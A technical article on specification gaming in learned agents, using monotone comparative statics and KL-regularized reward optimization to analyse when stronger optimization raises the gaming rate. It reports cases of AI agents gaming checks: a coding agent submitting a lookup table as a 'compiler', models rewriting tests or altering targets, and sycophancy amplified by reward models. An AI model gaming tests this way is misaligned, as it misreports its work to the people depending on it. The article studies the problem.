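# When stronger optimization increases specification gaming in learned agents

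## What are specification gaming and optimization pressure, and how are they measured?

Specification gaming, or reward hacking, is behaviour that raises a learned agent's measured score without serving the purpose the score stands for. It can arise wherever designers train or select a system by scoring it. Designers can seldom score what they want directly, so they use a score that a computer can calculate, such as the share of tests a program passes or the output of a model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. This score is the proxy reward, R̂. The true reward, R, is what the designers want. The agent's policy is its probability of producing each possible output. Optimization pressure is how hard training or selection pushes the policy towards outputs with a high R̂.

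### A coding agent and its tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents thirty programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a common data format to an operating-system kernel. For each task, the agent received a written specification and a suite of visible tests that each checked one feature in isolation. A second suite, hidden from the agent, tested the same features in combination, as a real user would use them, and added no new requirements. The pass rate on the visible tests serves as R̂, and the pass rate on the hidden tests stands in for R.

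One task was to write a C compiler. OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran the visible test programs through the compiler already installed on the machine, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and delivered a "compiler" that looked up each input in the table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent favours the candidate with the best score on the visible tests, so it chose the table.

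### Gaming rate, true reward and gap

Researchers who report more reward hacking may have measured the gaming rate (the share of an agent's outputs that are specification gaming), the level of true reward, or the gap between proxy and true reward. These three measures do not always rise or fall together. Suppose that every attempt at a coding problem is an honest solution, a gamed solution, or a failure. An honest solution has R̂ = 1 and R = 1. A gamed solution passes the tests without solving the problem, so it has R̂ = 1 and R = 0. A failure scores 0 on both. A round of optimization then changes the mix as follows.

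| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 75% | 20% |
| Honest solutions | 20% | 64% |
| Gamed solutions (the gaming rate) | 5% | 16% |
| Average proxy reward | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Average true reward | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Gap | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Gamed share of passing solutions | 20% | 20% |

Both the gaming rate and the true reward have more than tripled. Whether this is good for the designers depends on how much harm a fake does them. In the table, a fake scores no worse than a failure. But if an undetected fake does more than four times as much harm as an honest solution does good, the true reward decreases between the same two columns.

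In the last row, gaming rises as a share of all outputs but stays the same as a share of the outputs that pass, so the choice of denominator determines whether gaming appears to increase. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses the second denominator when it tests models on ordinary coding problems. This makes sense because a model that fails every visible test would otherwise appear to have a gaming rate of zero, even though it has given no evidence that it avoids gaming. The first denominator is better suited to measuring how many gamed outputs reach the user.

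In the table, the gap equals the gaming rate only because the true reward is exact, takes the values 0 and 1, and is never 1 when the proxy is 0. Khalifa and colleagues built their main environment to nearly meet these conditions. The agent must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it can edit both the file with its answer and the file with the test. A run counts as hacking when the test passes but the arithmetic is wrong, and a computer can check this automatically.

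Gaming is harder to distinguish from ordinary mistakes in realistic tasks. In *SpecBench*, one typical database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the agent had written separate code for each kind of query and the pieces could not share information. Zhao and colleagues count the whole 65-point difference as a reward hacking gap, but they also say this failure was not deliberate hacking, and they found deliberate exploits to be rare. Khalifa and colleagues do not treat passing visible tests and failing hidden ones as evidence of hacking by itself, since ordinary mistakes have the same effect. They had a language model judge each solution instead. Its agreement with human labels ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a gaming rate measured this way includes the judge's errors.

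A gap between the proxy score and the true reward can open even without an exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) considers a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent random noise. Selecting outputs with high proxy scores then partly selects for favorable noise. If the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, an output whose proxy score is two points above average has a true reward only one point above average, on average. As the proxy score increases, the gap widens, but the average true reward also keeps rising.

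Measuring the gap also requires a common scale, which pass rates have but learned reward models lack. Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. Before comparing scores, they shifted each model's scores so that the agent's starting behaviour averaged zero, and they recalibrated the proxies.

### Optimization strength

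The base policy, π0, is the agent's behaviour before the optimization under study. For a language model it is usually the model after it has learned to imitate written examples. The common training recipe credits the agent for proxy reward and charges it for leaving π0. It looks for the policy π that maximizes

E_π[R̂(y)] − (1/s) · KL(π ‖ π0).

Here y is an output, and E_π[R̂(y)] is the average proxy reward of outputs drawn from π. KL(π ‖ π0) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π0(y)) over outputs drawn from π, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more probability on outputs that are rare under π0. The optimization strength s is positive. Papers usually write the penalty coefficient as β = 1/s, so a weaker penalty means a larger s.

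Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, set out this objective for language models together with its solution:

π_s(y) = π0(y) · exp(s · R̂(y)) / Z_s.

Z_s is the sum of π0(y) · exp(s · R̂(y)) over all outputs. It only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the policy can also be written as π_s ∝ π0 · exp(s · R̂), where ∝ means "proportional to". *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the result by substitution. For any policy π, the objective equals (1/s) · log Z_s − (1/s) · KL(π ‖ π_s). Only the second term depends on π. Since a KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two policies are identical, π_s is the only policy that maximizes the objective.

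So optimization reweights the base policy. For two outputs y and y′, the odds of y against y′ are their odds under π0 multiplied by exp(s · (R̂(y) − R̂(y′))). An output that π0 never produces still has zero probability at any s, and two outputs with equal proxy reward keep their relative odds. When s is very small, the policy is close to π0. As s grows, probability concentrates on the outputs with the highest R̂. Korbak and colleagues point out that with no penalty, the best policy produces only those outputs, even where R̂ is a perfect measure.

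The table above follows this formula. At s ≈ 2.5, exp(s) = 12, so failures keep their weight of 0.75, while honest solutions go from 0.20 to 2.4 and gamed ones from 0.05 to 0.6. Dividing by the total, 3.75, gives 20% failures, 64% honest solutions and 16% gamed ones. The divergence from the base policy is 0.67 nats. As s rises further, the gaming rate never exceeds 20%, and the true reward keeps rising towards 0.80.

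The formula gives the policy an ideal optimizer would reach. Real training runs only approximate it, and may stop short of it or drift elsewhere. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the widely used algorithms optimize substitutes for the exact objective.

### Other ways to raise the pressure

Multiplying the proxy reward R̂ by a constant c, while leaving the penalty unchanged, makes the exponent s · c · R̂. Making the reward ten times larger therefore has the same effect as making s ten times larger.

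Best-of-n involves no training. The system draws n outputs from π0 and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, and a larger n means more pressure. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, describes how this affects automated research agents. When a search ranks more runs, the top run's score is more likely to overstate its quality. Researchers usually compute the distance from the base policy as log n − (n−1)/n. Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000, which is about 10 nats by this formula. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that the formula gives an upper bound, although much of the literature had assumed it was exact. The bound is close when the n samples rarely contain duplicates, but it can also be far off. With two equally likely outputs, the real divergence never exceeds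 log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. In the coding example, best-of-6 with ties broken at random raises the pass rate to 82% at a real divergence of 0.72 nats, and the formula gives 0.96.

More training steps also move the policy further from π0. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no KL penalty, whereas for best-of-n it grows roughly with log n. Adding the penalty had much the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without adding optimization pressure. KL is still a reasonable measure of optimization within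 one method.

Making an agent more capable is different from increasing s. Capability changes what the agent can do at a given s, whether honestly or by gaming, and it enters the formula through π0 and the set of possible outputs. A stronger programmer solves more problems but can also find more loopholes, so it isn't obvious in advance whether greater capability will increase or decrease gaming.

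### Unhackable proxies

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalizes the question of whether a proxy can be safe under any amount of optimization pressure. A proxy and a true reward function are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that π′ has higher expected proxy reward than π but lower expected true reward. If no such pair exists, the two functions are unhackable, and moving to a policy within the set that has higher expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

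Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, and the total is the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but less true reward. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's choice to clean or leave each room is fixed, but it becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else then gets a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.5, so it has a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than one that always cleans just the kitchen, which gets 0 and 1.

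The general theorem concerns the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random. In the abstract, Skalse and colleagues state that two rewards can be unhackable on this set only if one of them is constant. The theorem itself allows one more case, in which both rewards rank all policies identically, so the proxy is as good as the true reward for every comparison. The theorem holds because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, which makes every reward function an even slope in the space of these frequencies. Unless one slope is flat or both point in exactly the same direction, the set of all stochastic policies always allows some small change of policy that goes up one slope and down the other. Looking only at policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy does not help, because these too can vary by small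 amounts in every direction.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem as a special case of a result about agents that plan with a faulty model of their environment. It also corrects a companion result by Skalse and colleagues, that useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite set of policies. The proof needs the further condition that the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on one line.

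The theorem shows that a harmful improvement exists, meaning that among all policies there are two for which more proxy reward means less true reward. Training may never go from one to the other. The definition is symmetric, so it also counts policies with low proxy reward and very high true reward, which Skalse and colleagues note an optimizer is unlikely to find. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". For example, the two rewards in the coding example are hackable, since an agent that always games has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, yet the true reward only rises along the whole path from π0 to very large s.

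Experiments also support this. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight language models directly by reinforcement learning in their number game. All eight had access to the same loophole, but only two learned to exploit it, while the others got better at the arithmetic. After imitation training in which about 1.2% of the examples were gamed, several of the models that had resisted also learned the exploit, and two of them reached gaming rates of 80 to 90%. The proxy was equally hackable in both experiments, but the base policy differed.

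*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) rejects the unhackability standard as too restrictive. It defines a proxy as a reward function that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of the base policy, and reward hacking as optimizing a proxy in a way that leaves the true reward below the base policy's level. The correlation requirement fits how designers choose proxies and excludes scores that were never sensible. Once a score qualifies as a proxy, however, only the true reward determines whether hacking has occurred. In the coding example, the correlation under π0 is 0.87 and the true reward triples, so this definition counts no hacking, although one output in six is a fake.

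Skalse and colleagues ask whether a bad pair of policies exists, and Laidlaw and colleagues compare an optimized policy with its starting point. Neither definition determines what happens as s increases. A claim that gaming grows with pressure means that the gaming rate rises, and never falls, as s, n, the reward scale or the agent's capability increases. Whether this happens depends on the proxy rewards of honest and gamed outputs and on how common each kind of output is under π0.

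## What does monotone comparative statics say about an agent that maximizes a score?

Monotone comparative statics is the part of economic theory about when a best choice moves in only one direction as a parameter changes. Economists developed it for questions such as whether a firm hires more workers when the price of its product rises. To apply it to specification gaming, treat the agent as a maximizer. It has a set of options, each with a proxy reward R̂(x) and a cost C(x), and it picks the option x with the largest value of

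s · R̂(x) − C(x).

The cost can be the effort an option takes, or its distance from the agent's earlier behaviour. The larger s is, the more the score counts relative to the cost. The penalized training objective from the previous section has the same form when multiplied by s. It becomes s times the average proxy reward minus the KL divergence, with a whole policy in place of x.

### The score and the cost never fall

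One conclusion holds for any set of options. Suppose x is a best option at strength s, and y is a best option at a larger strength t. Then

s · R̂(x) − C(x) ≥ s · R̂(y) − C(y),

t · R̂(y) − C(y) ≥ t · R̂(x) − C(x).

Adding the two lines and cancelling the costs leaves (t − s) · (R̂(y) − R̂(x)) ≥ 0. Since t is larger than s, R̂(y) is at least R̂(x). The first line then gives C(y) − C(x) ≥ s · (R̂(y) − R̂(x)) ≥ 0. So stronger optimization never lowers the score or the cost of the chosen option. Economists call this a revealed-preference argument, because it uses only the fact that the agent picked each option when the other was available.

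The same two lines show when the agent switches, because if the score rises, the extra cost per extra point must lie between s and t. For example, an agent moves from an option with score 2 and cost 1 to one with score 5 and cost 6 when s passes 5/3, because the move adds three points and five units of cost.

In economics this is the law of supply, with s corresponding to the price. Wolitzky derives it in the lecture slides *Monotone Comparative Statics, with Applications to Producer Theory* for a firm that sells a quantity x at price p and earns p · x − C(x). A higher price never reduces the quantity the firm sells, whatever its technology. In the coding example of the previous section, the average proxy reward and the KL divergence likewise rose together.

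*Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963) covers any real-valued objective on any set. In this setting, it implies that an option that maximizes s · R̂(x) − C(x) also has the highest score among all options with the same or lower cost. The converse can fail. Suppose a third option, with a score of 3 and a cost of 4, is added to the two above. An agent with a budget of 4 would pick it, but no value of s makes it the best, because it beats the lower-cost option only when s is above 3 and the higher-cost one only when s is below 1. A hard limit on how far an agent may move can therefore lead to behaviour that no penalty for moving would produce.

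The lemma ranks options only by score, and a higher score can come with more gaming, less gaming or none. Gaming is one of the inputs an agent uses to produce its score, and the agent may use less of it as the score rises, just as a firm that sells more at a higher price may use less of one of its inputs. To draw a conclusion about gaming, we need to order the options by how much gaming they contain.

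### When gaming is the only choice

The simplest case has one activity. Let x be the number of visible tests whose answers a coding agent writes directly into its program. An objective f(x, s) has increasing differences if the gain from moving to any higher choice x′ from a lower choice x, f(x′, s) − f(x, s), never shrinks as s rises. Here the gain is

s · (R̂(x′) − R̂(x)) − (C(x′) − C(x)),

so the condition holds exactly when more gaming never lowers the score. Topkis (1978), in *Minimizing a Submodular Function on a Lattice*, developed the theory in which increasing differences guarantee that the best choice of a single activity never falls. For an agent whose only decision is how much to game, stronger optimization then never reduces gaming.

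Because an agent may have several best choices at the same s, the theorem compares sets of choices. In the strong set order, a set A is at least as high as a set B if, for every a in A and every b in B, the larger of the two belongs to A and the smaller belongs to B. If writing in three answers is a best choice under weak pressure and writing in two is a best choice under strong pressure, then both must be best choices at both levels of pressure. Neither the largest nor the smallest best choice falls as pressure rises, but an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily could still go from three to two. Sarver (2021), in *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes*, gives a stricter condition that rules this out, and the objective here meets it if every extra bit of gaming strictly raises the score.

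Single crossing, a weaker condition than increasing differences, also suffices. It requires that if a higher choice is at least as good as a lower one, it stays at least as good at every larger s, and if it is strictly better, it stays strictly better. The gain from the higher choice may shrink as s rises, but it may not turn negative. However, an added penalty can break single crossing. Suppose an agent gains 5 from gaming under weak pressure and 2 under strong pressure, so it games in both cases. A safeguard that penalizes gaming by 3 changes these gains to 2 and −1, so the agent now stops gaming when the pressure rises. Sarver proves that single crossing holds under every added penalty proportional to x only if the original objective has increasing differences. Designers seldom know how large a penalty an agent faces for gaming, so increasing differences is the more useful condition to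 check.

The older way to reach such results uses calculus to find the point where the objective has zero slope and work out how that point moves as a parameter changes. This requires a smooth, concave objective (each extra unit of the activity adds less than the one before) and a best choice away from the edge of the range. The newer proofs compare two best choices directly, as the revealed-preference lemma does. They don't use slopes, so they don't need concavity, which only ensured that the point of zero slope was a maximum and not a minimum.

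This generality matters because gaming often comes in jumps. A table of stored answers takes a fixed effort to set up, and each answer after that takes little more. Because the theorems are so general, they give only the direction of a change. In Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2022), *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle*, the curvature of the adjustment costs affects how fast a choice responds but not which way it moves.

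### Gaming alongside honest work

Most agents that can game can also do honest work. We can write a plan as a pair (g, h), where g is the amount of gaming and h is the amount of honest work. One plan is higher than another if it has at least as much of both activities and more of at least one. Some plans are not comparable. For example, a plan with only gaming is neither higher nor lower than a plan with only honest work.

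The join of two plans takes the larger amount of each activity, and the meet takes the smaller amount. The strong set order extends to plans, with the join in place of the larger number and the meet in place of the smaller. A set of plans is a lattice if it contains the join and the meet of every two of its members. If each activity is a yes-or-no choice, the four possible plans form a lattice, since the join of gaming alone and honest work alone is doing both, and their meet is doing neither. If the agent has time for only one activity, it can't do both, and the remaining three plans don't form a lattice.

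Suppose the four plans have the following scores and costs.

| Plan | Score R̂ | Cost C | Value at s = 0.4 | Value at s = 1 | Value at s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaming | 2 | 1 | −0.2 | 1 | 3 |
| Honest work | 5 | 6 | −4 | −1 | 4 |
| Both | 5 | 7 | −5 | −2 | 3 |

The agent does nothing until s = 0.5, where 2s − 1 reaches zero. It then games until s = 5/3, where 5s − 6 overtakes 2s − 1, and works honestly after that. It never does both, because doing both has a higher cost than honest work alone and earns the same score. As s increases, the chosen plan's score rises from 0 to 2 to 5 and its cost from 0 to 1 to 6, as the lemma requires, but gaming appears and then disappears.

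Increasing differences hold in this example, because adding an activity never lowers the score. The objective lacks supermodularity, the condition that doing more of one activity never lowers the gain from doing more of another. For four plans, this condition is

f(both) + f(nothing) ≥ f(gaming) + f(honest work).

The left side is 5s − 7 and the right side is 7s − 7, so the condition fails at every positive s. Gaming adds two points if the agent does nothing else, but none if it already does the honest work.

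Topkis proved that if the plans form a lattice and the objective is supermodular in the plan and has increasing differences in the plan and the parameter, then the best plans never fall in the strong set order as the parameter rises. Increasing differences make the parameter's direct effect on each activity positive or zero, and supermodularity keeps the activities' effects on each other from working against that direct effect. Without supermodularity, the result can fail even when the objective is smooth and concave. In an example from Sarver, a higher parameter t makes each of two activities more worthwhile on its own, but more of either activity makes the other less worthwhile. As t goes from 1 to 3, the best amount of one activity rises from 1/2 to 13/6, and the best amount of the other falls from 1/2 to 1/6.

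If doing both scores 7 instead, with the rest of the table unchanged, gaming adds two points whether or not the agent also works honestly. Both sides of the inequality then equal 7s − 7, so the objective is supermodular. The agent still starts gaming at s = 0.5. It adds honest work at s = 1.2 and continues gaming as s rises further.

When doing both scores between 5 and 7, gaming adds a little to the score from honest work. If doing both scores 5.5, the agent starts gaming at s = 0.5, switches to honest work alone at s = 5/3, and resumes gaming alongside honest work at s = 2, where the extra half point becomes worth its cost of 1. Someone who ended an experiment at s = 1.9 would wrongly conclude that gaming had stopped for good. If doing both scores more than 5.6, the agent moves straight from gaming alone to doing both, so it never stops gaming.

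The return of gaming is consistent with a theorem about objectives of the form s · R̂(x) − C(x). *Single-Crossing Differences on Distributions* (Kartik, Lee and Rappoport, 2019) shows that the values of s at which any given plan is best form a single interval, because each plan's value is a straight line in s and two different lines cross at most once. Plans can therefore always be ordered so that the agent's choice only moves up as s rises, and here the order is by score. Once the agent leaves a plan for a better one, it never returns to that plan, but an activity such as gaming can return as part of another plan.

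The risk that gaming rises steadily with optimization is therefore greatest when gaming adds to honest work instead of replacing it. If a grader mistakenly rewards length as well as correctness, padding raises the score of a correct answer as much as that of a wrong one, so an agent that learns to answer correctly still has the same reason to pad. By contrast, a program that honestly passes every visible test gains nothing by also storing the expected answers.

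Gaming that replaces honest work declines only if the honest plan eventually scores more. If we swap the two plans in the table, so that honest work scores 2 at a cost of 1 and gaming scores 5 at a cost of 6, the agent works honestly from s = 0.5 and switches to gaming at s = 5/3. The C compiler that Zhao and colleagues describe is similar because the lookup table outscored the honest compiler on the visible tests.

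### How much the activities must reinforce each other

A weaker condition, quasisupermodularity, can replace supermodularity, just as single crossing can replace increasing differences. An objective is quasisupermodular if, for any two plans x and y, whenever x is at least as good as their meet, their join is at least as good as y, and the same holds with "strictly better" in place of "at least as good". The condition restricts only the signs of the gains, not their sizes. In the table, if gaming is better than doing nothing, then combining gaming with honest work must be better than honest work alone.

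Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, proved that two conditions on the objective are together necessary and sufficient for the best plans never to fall when the parameter s rises or the set of available plans moves up in the strong set order. The objective must be quasisupermodular in the plan, and it must have single crossing in the plan and s. Single crossing is necessary because the agent might have only two plans to choose from, one higher than the other. If the higher plan were better at a small s and worse at a larger one, the best plan would fall as s rose.

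The condition is necessary only for a conclusion that must hold for every set of plans, so a particular agent can behave monotonically without meeting it. Suppose gaming and honest work together score 6. With all four plans available, the agent starts gaming at s = 0.5, does both from s = 1.5, and never stops gaming. Yet the objective is not quasisupermodular at s = 0.75, where gaming alone is worth 0.5, honest work alone −2.25 and both −2.5. If the designers forbid honest work, the agent games. If they require honest work, it does the work and does not game, because the one extra point is worth less than its cost. This failure of quasisupermodularity can be useful to designers, who can remove the gaming at this level of pressure by requiring honest work.

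### Comparing two settings

An evaluator often has only two settings to compare, such as the same model before and after training. *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"* (Amir and Rietzke, 2025) shows that weaker conditions are enough in such cases. The two objectives need not be quasisupermodular if some quasisupermodular objective lies between them. This means that any move to a higher plan that raises the low objective also raises the middle one, and any such move that raises the middle objective also raises the high one. The sets of plans must also be in order.

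One of their examples compares an emissions tax with a research subsidy for a polluting firm that chooses its output and research spending. Neither the firm's objective under the tax nor its objective under the subsidy has to be quasisupermodular, but its profit without either policy lies between them. If that profit is quasisupermodular, the firm chooses at least as much output and research under the subsidy as under the tax.

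The same reasoning applies to the four plans with their original scores. At s = 0 the agent minimizes cost. Costs add up (1 + 6 = 7), so this objective is supermodular and can serve as its own middle objective. Adding an activity never lowers the score, so the best plans at any positive s are at least as high as those at s = 0. This is trivial in the table, where the agent starts by doing nothing, but it also holds for an agent that already games out of habit, as long as its costs also add up. Between s = 1 and s = 2 there is no suitable middle objective, and gaming disappears. A comparison with an untrained agent can therefore show a rise in gaming even when a comparison between two trained agents shows a fall.

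An agent may also face a penalty for changing its plan. Dekel and colleagues study a chooser who starts with a best plan and then incurs a penalty for any change it makes when the parameter rises. Under Milgrom and Shannon's conditions, some best new plan is still at least as high as the old one. The penalty can take almost any form, including a fixed amount for any change, as long as cancelling all the increases in a proposed change, or all the decreases, never makes the penalty larger. This condition would fail for an agent that could swap gaming for honest work without penalty but was penalized for starting or stopping either one separately.

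If, in addition, shrinking any part of a change never raises its cost, the chooser responds less when change is costly than when it is free. A short or heavily penalized training run would then understate how much gaming a longer run produces. This result also requires the activities to reinforce each other. Wolitzky gives the example of a firm that can make $10 of output from two units of labour, or from one unit of labour and one machine. Labour costs $2 a unit and a machine costs $3, so the firm uses two units of labour. If labour rises to $6 a unit before the firm can get a machine, it shuts down and uses no labour. Once it can get the machine, it uses one unit of labour. Its use of labour changes more in the short run than in the long run because labour and machines are substitutes at one level of use and complements at another.

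### Agents that do not find the best option

All these theorems compare best choices, and training does not always find them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that there is a limit in principle to how exactly general-purpose AI systems can optimize a given objective. Even the revealed-preference lemma weakens when the agent makes errors. If each choice can fall short of the best by up to ε, the two inequalities add up only to

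R̂(y) ≥ R̂(x) − 2ε/(t − s).

A large increase in s still almost guarantees that the score does not fall, but a small increase doesn't guarantee this. The error can also prolong gaming. In the original table, honest work beats gaming by 3s − 5, so an agent that tolerates a shortfall of 1 may continue gaming until s = 2.

The order in which an agent tries its options also matters. Suppose an agent can only start or stop one activity at a time, and s rises slowly. It begins gaming at s = 0.5. At s = 1.8 honest work alone would be best, but the agent would first have to stop gaming or do both, and either step lowers its value. It therefore keeps gaming until s = 2, when adding honest work no longer lowers its value. After that it can raise its value by 1 by dropping the gaming. Another agent that starts from nothing at s = 1.8 takes up honest work at once, since that is worth 3 and gaming is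 worth 2.6. The two agents therefore behave differently at s = 1.8 even though they have the same options and objective.

An agent may also never try the best option. The models that Khalifa and colleagues trained differed in this respect, and those that learned to hack did not all use the same exploit. The 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5 learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. It reached a peak hacking rate of about 60% by changing the target number to match an expression it could already produce. The 7-billion-parameter version needed imitation training first, then reached about 96% by rewriting the test so that it always passed. Both exploits were available to both models, so a list of the options and their scores would not have predicted which one each model used.

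When a training run finds an exploit, gaming can spread quickly. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step where at least half of sampled attempts are hacks, and predicts it from a few earlier training runs. The predictions can identify the training prompts that contribute most to hacking, and later runs confirmed that using them to choose prompts delays hacking. The theorems cannot predict an onset because they compare the best choices at two values of s and leave out the training steps in between.

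A trained agent also seldom follows a single plan. Khalifa and colleagues' larger model hacked in 96.3% of attempts when it always chose the most probable next word, and in 85.0% when it sampled each word from its probabilities. Probability distributions over plans generally do not form a lattice, but *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* (Che, Kim and Kojima, 2019) recovers the main theorems from a weaker structure.

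## When does stronger optimization raise the gaming rate?

Under the penalized training objective, the agent produces output y with probability π_s(y) = π0(y) · exp(s · R̂(y)) / Z_s. We can use this formula to calculate the gaming rate at every optimization strength s and find when the rate rises.

### Gamed outputs compared with the rest

Let G(y) be 1 if the output y is specification gaming and 0 if it is not. The gaming rate γ(s) is the average of G under π_s. The logarithm of the formula is log π0(y) + s · R̂(y) − log Z_s. When s increases, the first term stays fixed, the second grows at the speed R̂(y), and log Z_s grows at a speed equal to the average proxy reward under π_s. Each output's probability therefore changes at the speed

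dπ_s(y)/ds = π_s(y) · (R̂(y) − E_{π_s}[R̂]).

Outputs that score above the current average gain probability, and outputs below it lose some. Adding up the changes for all gamed outputs gives

dγ/ds = E_{π_s}[G · R̂] − E_{π_s}[G] · E_{π_s}[R̂] = Cov_{π_s}(G, R̂),

the covariance of gaming and proxy reward under the current policy. Since G is always 0 or 1, we can also write it as

dγ/ds = γ · (1 − γ) · (m₁ − m₀),

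where m₁ is the average proxy reward of the gamed outputs and m₀ that of all other outputs, both under π_s. The gaming rate rises exactly while gamed outputs score higher on average than the rest. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, states the same identity for the share of any flagged set under this kind of reweighting.

The true reward does not appear in the identity. "The rest" includes failures as well as honest solutions. If the agent mostly fails, the failures keep m₀ low, so gaming can rise even when an honest solution scores far more than a hack.

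Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, compare π_s with the base policy directly. They study sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a user's false belief, but their result applies to any behaviour. The total change in the behaviour's rate is its covariance with exp(s · R̂) under π0, divided by the average of exp(s · R̂) under π0. For small s this is roughly s · Cov_{π0}(G, R̂), so the rate rises at first if responses with the behaviour have a higher average score under the base policy than responses without it, and falls if they have a lower one.

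The direction can reverse under stronger pressure, because a few rare outputs with very high scores come to dominate. Suppose 90% of outputs are honest and score 1, 9.9% are clumsy hacks that score 0, and 0.1% are skilful hacks that score 3. This counts failed attempts as gaming, as the detector in *SimHack* does. The hacks score only 0.03 on average, so the gaming rate falls at first, from 10% to 4.6% at s = 1. But as s increases, the skilful hacks become more common relative to all other outputs, and the gaming rate reaches 77% at s = 4.

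Shapira and colleagues tested whether the average scores predict if stronger optimization will raise or lower sycophancy. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken suggestion, and had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers ran best-of-n with a different model, sycophancy increased with n on those prompts and decreased on the others. The prediction could have failed, because best-of-n with a large n depends on the highest scores, and the best-scoring answers could have differed from the average ones.

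### One base policy, three ways of scoring

Suppose 90% of the base policy's attempts fail and score 0, 9% are hacks, and 1% are honest solutions. The gaming rate under stronger optimization depends on how the hacks and honest solutions score.

| Score of a hack | Score of a solution | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2.25 | s = 4 | s = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9% | 21% | 46% | 77% | 90% |
| 2 | 1 | 9% | 42% | 89% | 99% | over 99.9% |
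| 1 | 2 | 9% | 20% | 32% | 14% | 0.3% |

With pass-or-fail scoring, hacks and honest solutions both score 1. Hacks start out nine times as common as honest solutions, and that ratio stays the same as optimization eliminates failures. The gaming rate therefore rises towards 90% and the share of honest solutions towards 10%. If hacks score 2 and honest solutions score 1, the gaming rate rises towards 100%.

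If hacks score 1 and solutions 2, the gaming rate is

γ(s) = 0.09 · exp(s) / (0.9 + 0.09 · exp(s) + 0.01 · exp(2s)).

The gaming rate peaks at about 32% near s = 2.25. At that point failures and solutions are equally common, so outputs that are not gamed score 1 on average, the same as a hack. After that, solutions outnumber failures, so the average score of outputs that are not gamed (m₀) is above that of hacks (m₁), and gaming declines. The rate falls to 14% at s = 4 and drops below its original 9% at s = 4.5.

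At s = 1, the gaming rate is 21% if solutions score the same as hacks and 20% if solutions score twice as much, because solutions are still so rare that their score hardly matters. An experiment that stopped at s = 1 could not show whether stronger optimization would move the gaming rate toward 90% or toward zero.

### A condition on every score level

To use the covariance identity, we have to check the sign of the covariance at every s, but a condition on the base policy can determine whether the gaming rate rises or falls for all s at once. Let q(r) be the share of outputs scoring r that are gamed. Optimization changes how often the agent gets each score, but outputs with equal scores keep their relative odds, so q(r) stays the same at every s. The gaming rate is the average of q(r) over the scores the agent gets.

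If q(r) never falls as the score r rises, the gaming rate never falls as s rises. To prove this, draw two outputs independently from π_s and call their scores r and r′. The covariance of gaming and proxy reward equals half the average of

(q(r) − q(r′)) · (r − r′).

The higher score never has the lower share of gaming, so this product is never negative, and neither is the covariance.

If the condition fails, some score a has a larger share of gaming than some higher score b. When every output of the base policy scores either a or b, optimization moves probability from a to b and the gaming rate falls. No weaker condition on q can therefore guarantee a rising gaming rate for every base policy. The gaming rate can still rise steadily for a particular base policy that doesn't meet the condition, for instance one that rarely produces the scores at which the condition fails.

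As s grows, the policy concentrates on the highest score that π0 can reach, so the gaming rate approaches the share of gamed outputs at that score. In the three cases, this share is 90%, 100% and 0%.

The result is an example of likelihood-ratio ordering. If t is larger than s, the probability of a score r under π_t divided by its probability under π_s is proportional to exp((t − s) · r), which rises with r, so raising t makes the agent more likely to score above any given threshold. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) uses the same argument to show that if the proxy is exactly the true reward, this kind of training shifts the whole distribution of quality upwards. He compares the KL penalty to an adjustment cost, and the policy to the choice probabilities in an economist's logit model.

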